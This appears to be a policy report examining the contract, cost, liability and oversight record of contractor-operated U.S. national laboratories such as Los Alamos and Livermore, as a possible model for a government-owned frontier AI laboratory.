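# The track record of contractor-operated national laboratories as a model for a nationalized AI lab

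## What a contractor-operated laboratory is and how its contract works

The United States government pays for most of its large research laboratories but hires a university, a company or a partnership of several organizations to run them, often for decades. Laboratories run this way developed the country's nuclear weapons, its Mars rovers and several of the world's largest particle accelerators.

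Some people who expect governments to want control of frontier AI point to the national laboratories as a precedent. Under this model, a government would take over the development of the most capable AI models and own the laboratory, while private managers would go on running it. There are about eighty years of evidence on the national laboratories' scientific results, construction costs, accidents, security lapses and changes of operator. Much of that evidence is hard to interpret without knowing the contract, because the significance of a cost overrun or a radiation leak depends on whether the contractor or the government pays for it.

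### Who owns the laboratory and who runs it

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory (GOCO), the government owns the site and equipment, and a hired organization, called the operator, manages the staff and daily work. The agency that funds the laboratory and sets its mission is called the sponsor. In a government-owned, government-operated laboratory (GOGO), the agency runs the laboratory itself with its own civil servants.

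Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a legal status under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither its sponsoring agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. It gets more access to government data, employees and facilities than an ordinary contractor, and it can see confidential data from other companies that supply the government. In return, it has to act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the agency. A university, a group of universities, another nonprofit or an industrial firm can run an FFRDC, as long as the center is an autonomous organization or a clearly separate unit of its parent.

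An institution can be both a GOCO and an FFRDC, only one of them, or neither. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico, is both. The Department of Energy owns the site, Triad National Security operates it, and the laboratory is on the official list of FFRDCs. The Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads, is only a GOCO. An FFRDC may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorizes it, and Pantex is a factory. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, runs four FFRDCs that study policy for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. It runs them from its own offices, so they are not GOCOs. The National Energy Technology Laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, but federal employees run it, which makes it the only GOGO among the department's 17 national laboratories.

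The Defense Department also has university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are similar to FFRDCs. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 15 of them. Like an FFRDC, a UARC has a long-term tie to its sponsor and access to sensitive information. It must also belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for other contracts. UARCs are also supervised less closely, since a Defense Department sponsor must approve every piece of work at an FFRDC before it goes on contract, but not at a UARC. In fiscal year 2023, federal agencies committed $355,000 to the smallest UARC and $963 million to the largest.

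### Wartime origin and the reasons given for it

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, signed contracts with organizations that already employed scientists and engineers rather than staff the laboratories and plants itself. The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

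The Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science, which oversees ten mostly unclassified laboratories, says in *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* that these contracts were meant to recruit leading scientific and technical talent and finish the work in time to win the war. This is a sponsor's account of its own system, written long afterwards, but Gallo gives a similar reason. Many people believed then, and still do, that federal employment rules are too rigid to attract and keep good researchers. A contractor is exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring.

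After the war Congress moved the bomb program from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories eventually passed to the Department of Energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the commission keep hiring contractors to manage government plants. The department's Office of Science quotes the reason offered at the time, which was to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry." The case for the model was therefore about getting people and know-how rather than saving money, which is relevant when critics judge the laboratories by their costs.

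Over the next two decades other agencies set up research centers along similar lines, and the government called them Federal Contract Research Centers. In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated science policy across the agencies, gave them their present name and set out what a center had to be. As Gallo lists the criteria, an FFRDC had to:

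- carry out or manage research and development under the direction of the federal government;
- have its own corporate existence, or form a separate unit within its parent organization;
- receive at least 70 percent of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency;
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, meaning about five years or more;
- work mostly or entirely in facilities that the government owned or had funded under the contract;
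- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

The White House's procurement office revised these rules in 1984, and in 1990 they went into the Federal Acquisition Regulation as section 35.017. Much of the 1967 list remains there in looser form, with more emphasis on the center's special access to information and the duties of objectivity and disclosure that come with it.

### The rule as it stands in 2026

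Agencies currently work from a rewritten version of this section. In 2025 the council that maintains the regulation began a general overhaul and posted shorter replacement text for each part. Agencies then adopted the new text through "class deviations," which are standing permissions to depart from the codified rule. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has told its staff to follow the new Part 35, which covers research contracts, instead of the codified one. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (Wiley, 2026), a law firm's analysis, reported that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the deviations. In September 2026 the council proposed adding the Part 35 overhaul to the regulation itself, with comments due by October 19.

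The new text, which the council published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the main features of the old. A sponsor and its FFRDC still need a written sponsoring agreement that states the center's purpose, settles who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends, provides for any retained earnings, and establishes whether the center may take work from anyone else. An agreement can run for no more than five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times, for up to five years each time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether somebody else could do the work.

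To set up a new FFRDC, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot meet its need effectively, publish a notice at least 90 days before it issues the contract action, and inform the White House science office. It must also have enough expertise to judge the center's work, and the head of the agency must approve the center. The requirement about existing sources could be hard to meet for an AI lab because private companies already build the most capable models, but an agency might argue that it needs something those companies do not offer, such as work on classified data.

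Congress has added restrictions for some sponsors. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must report to Congress on any FFRDC created on or after June 2, 1986, then wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations on it. Gallo adds that every defense appropriations bill since 1993 has prohibited the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs. Neither restriction covers the Department of Energy.

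### The size of the system

As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 FFRDCs, by Gallo's count. The Department of Energy had 16 and the Defense Department 10. Twenty-six of the 41 were research and development laboratories, 10 were study centers like RAND, and 5 did systems engineering, which means helping an agency specify, choose and test complicated equipment.

Together the centers spent over $31 billion of federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024. That was 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953 and 12 percent in 1988. Their work has also become more applied. Between 2007 and 2024, basic research fell from 38 to 21 percent of their federally funded work, while applied research rose from 25 to 40 percent.

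The money is concentrated in a few centers. The table lists the seven largest, using figures Gallo compiled from the National Science Foundation's survey. These figures cover only federally funded research and development, not the laboratories' whole budgets.

| Laboratory | Sponsor | Operator | Federally funded R&D, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Department of Energy | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | $4.58 billion |
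| Los Alamos | Department of Energy | Triad National Security, LLC | $3.92 billion |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | NASA | California Institute of Technology | $2.65 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | Department of Energy | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | $2.19 billion |
| Oak Ridge | Department of Energy | UT-Battelle, LLC | $2.09 billion |
| Idaho | Department of Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC | $1.59 billion |
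| Pacific Northwest | Department of Energy | Battelle Memorial Institute | $1.59 billion |

The top five account for about half of the total. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, account for about a third. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, oversees all three. Much of the evidence about "the national laboratories" is therefore about nuclear weapons work, which is secret and hazardous and has only one customer.

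### Setting the mission and employing the staff

The Department of Energy's laboratories and weapons plants run under management and operating contracts. Subpart 17.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines such a contract as an agreement for the operation, maintenance or support of a government-owned or government-controlled research, production or testing establishment devoted wholly or mainly to a major program of the agency. Only an agency with authority from Congress can use one. The head of the agency must authorize each contract in writing and cannot delegate the decision.

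The government sets the laboratory's purpose and the objectives of its research programs, and imposes controls for safety, security and the use of public money. The operator decides how to do the work and manages the laboratory day to day. The government cannot hand over some functions under this kind of contract, including the supervision of federal employees, police and regulatory powers (though the operator may guard the site), and decisions on basic government policy.

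In practice, the boundary between what to do and how to do it can shift considerably. *Subpart 17.6* directs contracting officers, the federal officials who sign and administer contracts, to ensure that the government has "broad and continuing rights to involve itself" in technical and managerial decisions where necessary. The Department of Energy also stations federal staff in a field office at each laboratory to supervise the operator. How much they should intervene has been disputed for decades, and several review commissions have considered the question.

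The operator employs the researchers. A physicist at Los Alamos works for Triad, so federal civil service rules on hiring and pay do not apply, although federal money pays the salary. The wartime founders wanted this exemption, and supporters of the model still value it more than any other feature. It has limits, because the government can refuse to reimburse costs it considers unreasonable, including pay.

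The work must also be at least substantially separate from the operator's other business. Many operators meet this condition by creating a company solely to run one laboratory. Triad, for example, is owned by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System, and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization in Ohio.

### Paying the costs and the fee

The government usually pays for research by reimbursing the contractor's allowable costs. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the old and new rules, reproduces the traditional explanation that nobody can specify research precisely enough, or estimate its cost confidently enough, to fix a price in advance. A company that sells the government trucks, by contrast, agrees on a price and takes the loss if the trucks cost more to build.

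Under the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *970.3204-1 Applicability*, the Department of Energy gives a laboratory's operator interest-free advance payments, usually into a special bank account from which the operator pays wages and suppliers. The government keeps title to the balance, ahead of any claim by the bank. An organization can therefore run a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year while risking almost none of its own capital. If a project costs twice the estimate, the government ordinarily pays the extra cost too.

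Reimbursement alone would not reward the operator for its work, so contracts commonly add a fee if the sponsor decides one is appropriate. The fee pays for the parent organizations' attention and reputation, the costs that the government will not reimburse, and the remaining risk. It also gives the sponsor a means of control, because part of it can depend on performance. A fixed fee is guaranteed, whereas the size of an award fee depends on the grade that the sponsor gives the operator each year. Some contracts also let the operator earn extra years, known as award terms. The DOE Office of Science lists several contracts with a base term of five years and up to 15 more that the operator could earn.

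### How directives enter the contract

The Department of Energy issues orders, which it calls directives, on subjects such as nuclear safety, security and project management. A directive binds an operator only if the department writes it into the contract. *970.5204-2 Laws, regulations, and DOE directives*, a clause for management and operating contracts, sets out the procedure for doing so.

The contract comes with two lists. List A covers laws and regulations and is for information only, since the operator must obey the law whether or not it is listed. List B contains directives, which bind the operator only if they are listed. To add or change a directive, the contracting officer notifies the operator in writing. The operator then has 30 days to report how compliance would affect costs, technical work and schedules. The contracting officer considers the reply, decides, and must inform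 the operator at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The two sides may then adjust other terms of the contract, including cost and schedule.

The operator can comment on changes to List B but cannot veto them, because the contracting officer can make them "by unilateral modification" at any time. This is unusual even within the department. Its general clause for other contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *952.204-78 DOE Directives*, provides for changes by bilateral modification, which needs the contractor's agreement. Operators do have one route to lighter requirements. If the department has approved a process for assessing the hazards of particular work, environmental, safety and health standards tailored to that work can replace the standard ones on List B.

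An operator must also impose the requirements on its subcontractors to the extent needed for compliance. The government reimburses the cost of compliance, so the operator's owners do not bear most of it, but meeting a new directive leaves the laboratory with less money and staff time for research.

### Liability for accidents

A visitor injured in an explosion at a laboratory, or neighbors suing over contaminated water, would normally bring the claim against the operator. The operator can usually treat its legal fees, settlements and court judgments as contract costs, which the government pays.

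The government does not reimburse the operator for every liability. *970.2803-2 Contract clause*, a provision of the department's procurement rules, puts the same clause on insurance, litigation and claims into every management and operating contract. Under that clause, the government will not reimburse a liability if the operator failed to carry the required insurance, or if the law or the contract otherwise makes the cost unallowable. The operator also pays if its senior managers caused the harm through willful misconduct, a lack of good faith or a failure to exercise prudent business judgment. For a nonprofit operator, such as a university, the test of prudent judgment applies only as far as the individual contract provides, so a company can have to pay for bad management in cases where a university would not. The government's promise to pay is also limited by the available funds, because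 the contract does not guarantee that Congress will appropriate more if they run short.

A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, requires the department to indemnify its contractors against claims from the public after a nuclear accident, up to a ceiling that Congress sets. Few private organizations would run a plutonium facility without that protection, since claims from a single bad accident could exceed the value of everything they own.

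The Treasury bears most of the direct cost of an accident, so the operator mainly risks its fee, its reputation and the contract itself. The sponsor has to rely on those three when it wants safer or more careful work. If an AI laboratory operated on the same terms, it would be unclear who would pay for harm from a stolen or misbehaving model, because Price-Anderson covers only nuclear incidents.

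### Why the staff and the site stay when the operator goes

The government can change operators without closing the laboratory because it owns or controls the land, buildings and equipment, and the mission belongs to the agency. *Subpart 17.6* lists the need for continuity, and for an orderly transfer of people and work to a new contractor, as one feature of a management and operating contract. In practice the incoming operator keeps nearly all of the existing workforce but brings in its own senior managers. When the Department of Energy awarded the Los Alamos contract to Triad in 2018, the scientists kept working in the same buildings on the same programs.

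This arrangement keeps the sponsor from depending entirely on one company. It also limits how much replacing the operator can accomplish, because a laboratory's culture comes largely from the thousands of people who stay.

Contracting officers must review each management and operating contract at least once every five years to determine whether a meaningful improvement in performance or cost is achievable. They must consider the operator's record, how replacing the operator would affect the program (including safety and national defense), and whether qualified organizations are likely to compete. The work is so specialized that, according to the regulation, the government often has little ability to create competition or replace a contractor. Battelle has a part in operating at least four of the seven centers in the table above, and it has run Pacific Northwest since the mid-1960s without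 having to compete for renewal.

### The bar on competing with private firms

An FFRDC sees confidential data from its sponsor's suppliers, uses government facilities, and can receive work from its sponsor without competition. Because private firms lack these advantages, the regulation bars an FFRDC from competing with them for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The center may answer an agency's request for information about its capabilities unless its sponsor forbids it. It may also work for other agencies when no private firm can supply what they need.

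The overhaul has made this language firmer. Under the codified rule, it was "not the Government's intent" that an FFRDC use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. *FAR Overhaul* states that an FFRDC "must not" do so.

Private contractors have complained that FFRDCs still take work that should be open to bids. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, a trade association, which argues that companies can now do systems engineering as well as the FFRDCs or better. The association's case is weaker for the research laboratories, and it has acknowledged that FFRDCs maintain laboratories and test facilities beyond those available to the government and its for-profit contractors.

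The bar on competing for federal work does not apply to the FFRDC's parent organization, or to the parent's other subsidiaries, in their work outside the FFRDC. Honeywell, whose subsidiary operates Sandia, can go on selling aerospace equipment to the government. Without this exception, few industrial firms would want to run a laboratory, because they would have to give up their federal business. But the exception lets a company run a laboratory for the government while also selling to it. The safeguards against misuse of that position are the separation between the laboratory and the rest of the firm, and the rule against organizational conflicts of interest. The separation would be harder to maintain for a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) than it is for Honeywell, because the laboratory and the company would have the same main product.

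## The Los Alamos and Livermore contract competitions and what followed

The University of California operated Los Alamos for more than sixty years without bidding. From 1952 it also ran Lawrence Livermore, the country's second nuclear weapons design laboratory, without bidding. The government put both contracts out to competition in the 2000s, and in 2018 it again chose an operator for Los Alamos. The scientists, buildings and sponsor stayed the same each time, so these competitions offer some of the best evidence on what a government gains by replacing an operator. A large flaw in this evidence is that the university belonged to every winning team.

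### Why the university had to compete

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made open bidding the norm for federal contracts but let an agency skip it to keep an FFRDC going. The Department of Energy often used this exception. According to its *Policy Regarding the Competition of Contracts* (2009), the department held only three competitions for management and operating contracts between 1984 and 1994. In the mid-1990s, it changed its rules to favor competition. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress also used annual spending acts to require the department to open these contracts to competition unless the Secretary of Energy waived the requirement and gave Congress the reasons.

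The Department of Energy's *Competing the Management and Operations Contracts for DOE's National Laboratories* (2003), written by an outside commission, counted eight competitions among 18 contractor-operated laboratories before the one for Los Alamos, including those for Brookhaven in New York, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Sandia. The department had put contracts out to bid when a laboratory's mission changed, when the operator performed badly, or when the operator chose to leave. Universities and other nonprofits held most of the contracts that it extended without competition. In January 2001 it extended the University of California's contract for Los Alamos and Livermore.

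Two years later, reports of theft, fraud and security lapses at Los Alamos grew into a public scandal. On April 30, 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham opened the next contract to bidders and blamed the university's "systemic management failures," as the Los Angeles Times reported in *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. He let the existing contract run until 2005 to avoid disrupting the work. Congress then passed a law in 2003 that required competitions for all three laboratories the university ran (Los Alamos, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley), and for Argonne and Ames (Eklund and Oakley, 2007, *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*, a briefing for the university's faculty).

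The department decided to hold the competitions before it had studied when competition helps a laboratory. It announced an expert commission on that question a day after announcing the competitions. Representative Judy Biggert asked at a hearing that July whether this was "putting the cart before the horse," according to Government Executive's *House panel questions contracting policies for national labs* (2003). A witness from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, supported competition as a management tool but cautioned, SpaceNews reported, that "just competing a contract does not ensure that contractor performance will improve."

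### The Blue Ribbon Commission's advice

The Blue Ribbon Commission reported in November 2003. Its six members, including two former senior officials of the department, favored competition, mostly on principle. They believed that the threat of losing a contract disciplines an operator in ways that oversight alone cannot, and that even a top laboratory can grow complacent without that threat. They interviewed operators, officials and retired laboratory directors but had no time to study each contract's history in depth, so they could not show that laboratories had improved after past competitions.

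Several of their findings raised problems for the policy. The department gave nearly every laboratory one of the top two grades out of five, so a decision to compete a contract had little to do with the yearly evaluations and looked like punishment for a scandal. Retired directors told them that competitions distracted managers, unsettled staff and led some talented scientists to leave. A bid cost $3 million to $5 million to prepare, while some universities earned less than $1 million a year for running a laboratory.

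The commission therefore wanted competition to be rare and predictable. The department's most senior officials would review each operator every year. An operator that had not improved after three years would receive a warning and face a competition if it had not improved significantly after two more. A consistently good operator would earn extra years, up to a total of 20, before the department considered other candidates. Nonprofit finalists would get up to $2 million toward the cost of bidding. The commission also advised against holding the Los Alamos and Livermore competitions at the same time, so that every qualified bidder could enter both.

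### Two contests with nearly the same winner

NNSA raised the fee for running Los Alamos to attract bids from industrial firms. The Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract* put the increase at a factor of nine. Bidders could propose a maximum fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million a year, with the amount paid depending on performance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The contract would last seven years, and the operator could earn up to 13 more. NNSA also required each bidder to be a separate company that existed only to perform the contract, so the University of California could no longer run the laboratory directly, even if it won.

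Of the two strong teams that entered, one joined the University of California with Bechtel, an engineering and construction firm, and two companies experienced in running nuclear sites, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. The university would supply the science, while its partners handled the security, safety and business management that critics had found lacking. The other team paired Lockheed Martin, the country's largest defense contractor, with the University of Texas. Lockheed already operated Sandia, which helped its reputation but also counted against it. Phil Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, warned that a firm running both laboratories would have a monopoly over the design and engineering of complete nuclear warheads.

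Both teams chose insiders to lead the laboratory. The university's candidate for director, Michael Anastasio, was running Livermore. Lockheed's candidate, C. Paul Robinson, had just stepped down as head of Sandia and had earlier spent nearly 20 years at Los Alamos.

A board of career civil servants spent five months evaluating the proposals, and in December 2005 NNSA chose the university's team. Tom D'Agostino, who made the decision, cited the team's scientific ability, key personnel, organizational structure and past performance, and called its proposal technically superior and the cheapest. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman said the new contract was "not a continuation of the previous contract." Joe Barton, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the department, did not believe the university could reverse what he called a "record of consistent failure."

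The Livermore award followed in May 2007. Dawson (2007), in *LLNL contract*, described the winning team as almost identical to the one at Los Alamos, with Battelle and Texas A&M University among the additions. It beat a team led by Northrop Grumman, another defense contractor. The fee was $45.5 million a year, and the contract again ran for seven years and could be extended by up to 13 more. George Miller stayed on as Livermore's director.

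The NNSA official who made the Livermore decision told Dawson that the university led the partnership at Los Alamos and Bechtel would lead at Livermore. However, the companies formed to run the two laboratories had nearly the same formal governance. According to Eklund and Oakley, the university and Bechtel each appointed three of the six voting members of each company's board. The university's appointee chaired both boards and could break most ties. The university also nominated each laboratory's director, while Bechtel nominated the deputy. The university, which had previously operated both laboratories, therefore kept a great deal of control over them.

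### What the change cost

Lucibella and Levine's *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*, in the American Physical Society's newspaper, compared the fees before and after the contract competitions.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Highest annual fee under the university alone | $7.65 million (1998) | $6.75 million (2005) |
| Fee in 2008 | $63 million | $30.9 million |
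| Fee in 2009 | $72 million | $47 million |

Taxes added even more to the cost of running Los Alamos. New Mexico levies a gross receipts tax on businesses that sell goods and services. The university had been exempt as a public institution, but the new company was not, and it paid the state between $74 million and $91 million a year. Livermore's operator paid California only $87,000 in 2009. The New Mexico tax moved federal research money into a state budget, so it was a loss to the laboratory though not to the public as a whole.

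Around 18,000 people moved from the university's payroll to those of the two companies. They kept their jobs and pay, but their pension and health benefits changed abruptly. Under the Los Alamos terms, employees could freeze the pension they had earned from the university and take the benefits offered to new staff. Anyone who chose to retire from the university's plan lost the guarantee of a job with the new operator.

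Livermore's workforce also fell from about 9,000 to 7,000 between 2006 and 2008. The laboratory laid off about 440 workers, roughly 150 of them scientists and engineers, and almost 1,500 more accepted buyouts. A laboratory spokesperson blamed the costs of the new contract, a lower budget, inflation and rising medical costs. The new contract cannot have been the whole reason, because Los Alamos had a larger tax bill and a larger fee but avoided significant layoffs in those years.

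A National Research Council committee estimated in *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) that fees, taxes, pension contributions and other changes cost the laboratories on the order of $100 million a year. This makes sense only as a rough figure for each laboratory, because the higher fee and the tax at Los Alamos came to more than $120 million by themselves. The committee concluded that the new contracts had left less money for science and engineering.

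How much less is uncertain, particularly at Livermore. Miller told the committee that the change had raised overhead there by $130 million a year, but the committee's own estimate was $70 million. These figures are about 11 percent and 6 percent of the $1.153 billion that Livermore received from the Department of Energy for science and engineering in fiscal year 2010. NNSA's office at Livermore reported that the government now paid less into the university's pension system, and that this saving offset a significant part of the higher fees and pension costs. The saving went to the government rather than the laboratory, so a laboratory manager could truthfully report a large loss while the net cost to taxpayers was considerably smaller.

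### Whether the larger fee distorted the science

Many staff thought the money had changed the laboratories' priorities. Employees who spoke to Lucibella and Levine, mostly anonymously, said managers avoided risk and cared more about earning the fee than about research. Livermore's chief research officer, Tomás Díaz de la Rubia, denied this, citing the newly completed National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, and a record number of industry research awards in 2009.

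The National Research Council committee looked into the complaint by visiting all three weapons laboratories, reading the operating contracts, holding open meetings, and talking with the three directors and dozens of scientists and engineers. It asked repeatedly for specific cases in which the fee had affected a decision about science, and received none. It also found very little in the contracts about how to manage research. Typically, 10 percent or less of the performance fee depended directly on the quality of science and engineering.

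The committee compared Los Alamos and Livermore with Sandia, which had kept the same operator since 1993, at a fee that stayed around $25 million a year. Sandia's staff described many of the same problems, so the committee inferred that the new contracts had not caused them. It put more blame on the relationship between NNSA and all three laboratories, which it thought was "becoming dysfunctional" as the government lost trust in the laboratories and supervised them in ever more detail. Scientists were spending time getting approval to work from home, buy office supplies or bring in visitors without security clearances.

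The comparison with Sandia is a good argument against blaming the change of operator for everything. The finding about fees is weaker because it rests on the absence of examples and on assurances from three directors whose employers earned the fees. Nobody had measured research quality before and after 2006. A bias toward safe projects would also be hard to document, since it would mostly mean experiments that nobody proposed. The committee warned that science could still deteriorate if fees rose too high or if the criteria for earning them discouraged experiments.

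Recruitment data showed no collapse. About 4 percent of Los Alamos staff left each year, and turnover at Livermore peaked at about 5 percent after the transition and layoffs. But one Livermore manager who hired computing specialists reported that the share of candidates accepting offers had fallen from 98 to 80 percent, while companies such as Google were also recruiting them.

### The department's verdict in 2009

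By the end of 2009 the Department of Energy had put 14 of its 16 FFRDC contracts out for competitive bidding at least once since 1994, 11 of them since 2004. Its review of the more recent competitions found that each solicitation for an Office of Science laboratory drew a single proposal, either from the existing operator or from a new company that included it, even though the department had issued draft solicitations, met potential bidders and offered significantly larger fees. The other laboratories attracted several bidders, but in three cases out of four the existing operator had a substantial share in the winning team.

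Each competition took at least 18 months of federal staff time, and bidders reported costs of $3 million to $5 million. The Department of Energy concluded that the performance of the new operators "has in most cases not surpassed that of the old," and that even without a competition it might have obtained whatever improvements did occur.

The department had an interest in reaching this conclusion because it was defending its freedom to extend contracts without bids. It offered no figures to support the comparison, and Livermore's new operator had been in place for only two years. But the department was also admitting that a policy it had pursued for more than a decade had achieved little. Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, decided that the department would choose between competition and extension case by case. Congress stopped renewing its annual requirement to compete contracts after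 fiscal year 2009.

### Los Alamos changes operator again

The company that took over Los Alamos in 2006 could have kept the contract for 20 years, but NNSA ended it eight years early after serious safety lapses. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture 'Needs Improvement,' According To NNSA* linked those lapses to shutdowns of the laboratory's plutonium facility and of a nuclear waste repository. NNSA asked for proposals in October 2017, received four, and chose Triad, a nonprofit, in June 2018. Bechtel was no longer involved, but the university remained as one of Triad's owners. Gallo notes that news reports raised doubts about how much could improve with one of the previous managers still on the team.

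The 2018 competition partly reversed the one in 2005, when NNSA used a high fee to bring in profit-making firms. A university executive credited Triad's 2018 victory to getting rid of the profit motive, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. NNSA offered Triad smaller fees than its predecessor could earn, and Exchange Monitor reported an expected saving of about $75 million over the life of a contract worth up to $20 billion. That is less than half of one percent of the contract's maximum value, so any real benefit would have to come from better management.

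GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a later review of the contract, found that the operator was improving in safety and other areas but still faced challenges. The review does not show whether the new operator caused the improvement, because NNSA had also changed the contract. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2020) compared the old and new versions and found that NNSA had rewritten the contract to improve safety and performance. NNSA could have tried some of those changes with the previous operator.

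### The schedule of future competitions

NNSA oversees eight laboratories, plants and test sites under management and operating contracts, and six of those contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. Holding all six competitions together would have strained NNSA's staff and left firms short of qualified people to propose as managers. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* sets out a plan to hold roughly one competition every other year over the coming decades. The table combines that plan with the contract end dates in force in 2026.

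| Site | Contract ends | Next competition planned for fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River Site | September 30, 2027 | 2026 |
| Y-12 | September 30, 2027 | 2027 |
| Nevada National Security Site | November 30, 2027 | 2029 |
| Kansas City National Security Campus | September 30, 2030 | 2030 |
| Livermore | September 30, 2031, with an option to 2032 | 2032 |
| Sandia | April 30, 2027 | 2036 |
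| Los Alamos | October 31, 2028 | 2038 |
| Pantex | October 31, 2029, with options to 2044 | None listed after the 2024 award |

The dates for Nevada, Sandia and Los Alamos are tentative, because NNSA has to decide whether to open each contract to competition or extend it, and get the Secretary of Energy's approval. The schedule has already slipped at Savannah River, where NNSA planned to award a new contract in 2026. In August 2026 NNSA was still evaluating proposals and extended the existing contract by a year (NNSA 2026).

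NNSA signed an extension of the Livermore contract without competition in November 2024. The minutes of the UC Regents' *National Laboratories Committee* (2026) confirm that the contract now runs to September 30, 2031, with an optional extra year. NNSA's strategy page also gives the 2031 date, as does a procurement record updated in June 2026 and reproduced by the contract database HigherGov. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list dated July 7, 2026, still shows the contract ending on September 30, 2026, but the list is out of date.

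NNSA had to justify that extension in writing. Its *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition* (2024) valued the additional years at about $26.2 billion and argued that a new operator would probably raise costs and put the laboratory's work at risk. NNSA expected no meaningful improvement from a competition. If the schedule holds, Livermore's operator will have gone 25 years without facing a rival bidder, longer than the 20-year limit the Blue Ribbon Commission proposed for the best performers.

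### What a new operator can change

A competition lets the sponsor replace the top managers, bring in firms with particular expertise, and rewrite the fee and other terms, but most of the staff stay. The 2005 terms guaranteed a job to every Los Alamos employee below top management. This was sensible because a mass departure of weapons designers would have done more harm than the mismanagement that prompted the competition.

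The sponsor's demands can matter more than who runs the laboratory, and changing the operator could not fix a problem that lay with the sponsor. Terry Wallace, a senior Los Alamos manager, told Lucibella and Levine that federal expectations became "extraordinarily different" on the day of the 2006 changeover. The government had asked bidders to be good stewards of science, but the annual contract rewarded compliance with rules on such things as conferences and bottled water. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, thought its governance was already broken by the time he left, and that the creation of NNSA and the move to a profit-making operator both made matters worse.

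Bechtel and its partners joined the management of Los Alamos in 2006 to strengthen security and nuclear operations, but the laboratory still had safety failures bad enough that they lost the contract. This is fairly strong evidence that adding corporate management does not by itself make a hazardous laboratory safe.

The threat of competition may do more good than the competitions themselves, as the Blue Ribbon Commission hoped, but only if the sponsor has somebody else to hire. The best-qualified organizations often run another laboratory already, which was the objection to Lockheed in 2005. A government seeking an operator for a frontier AI laboratory would have a similar problem if the most capable candidates were developers with competing models.

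The penalty for failure can still be large. By losing eight years at Los Alamos, the company's owners missed out on several hundred million dollars in possible fees, at about $60 million a year. The owners did not bear this loss equally. Bechtel lost its place at the laboratory, while the University of California, which had chaired the company's board, returned as part of Triad.

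## Annual grades and fees as a means of control

Between competitions, a sponsor's main financial hold over an operator is the award fee and the yearly grade that determines it.

The Department of Energy began using performance-based contracts at its laboratories in 1994. According to GAO's *National Laboratories* (1999), the change was still under way five years later, and the department needed to assess its effect.

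### The yearly cycle

The cycle follows the federal fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30. NNSA writes a Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan for each site, which sets the year's goals and how much of the award fee depends on each. In the Livermore plan for fiscal year 2026, NNSA set six broad goals, each with several objectives. Most objectives are general, such as delivering "effective, efficient, and responsive" safety management. A few "key outcomes" are specific and have deadlines, such as finishing the conceptual design of a planned innovation center by September 30.

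NNSA can change the plan during the year, preferably with the operator's agreement. The operator's president and two federal officials signed a revised Livermore plan at the end of April 2026, almost seven months into the year it covered. The revision added key outcomes for the second half of the year.

Federal staff at the field office and at headquarters collect evidence from inspections, audits and project reviews. They also use the contractor assurance system, through which the operator finds and reports its own problems. They give the operator feedback twice a year, and the operator submits a self-assessment at the end. NNSA then writes a Performance Evaluation Report that gives each goal a rating and a percentage:

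| Rating | Share of the award fee earned |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% |
| Very Good | 76–90% |
| Good | 51–75% |
| Satisfactory | No more than 50% |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% |

An operator that meets its requirements without exceeding them can therefore lose half or more of the award fee. But officials judge the objectives within a goal together, without fixed weights, so good purchasing and legal work can offset weak security.

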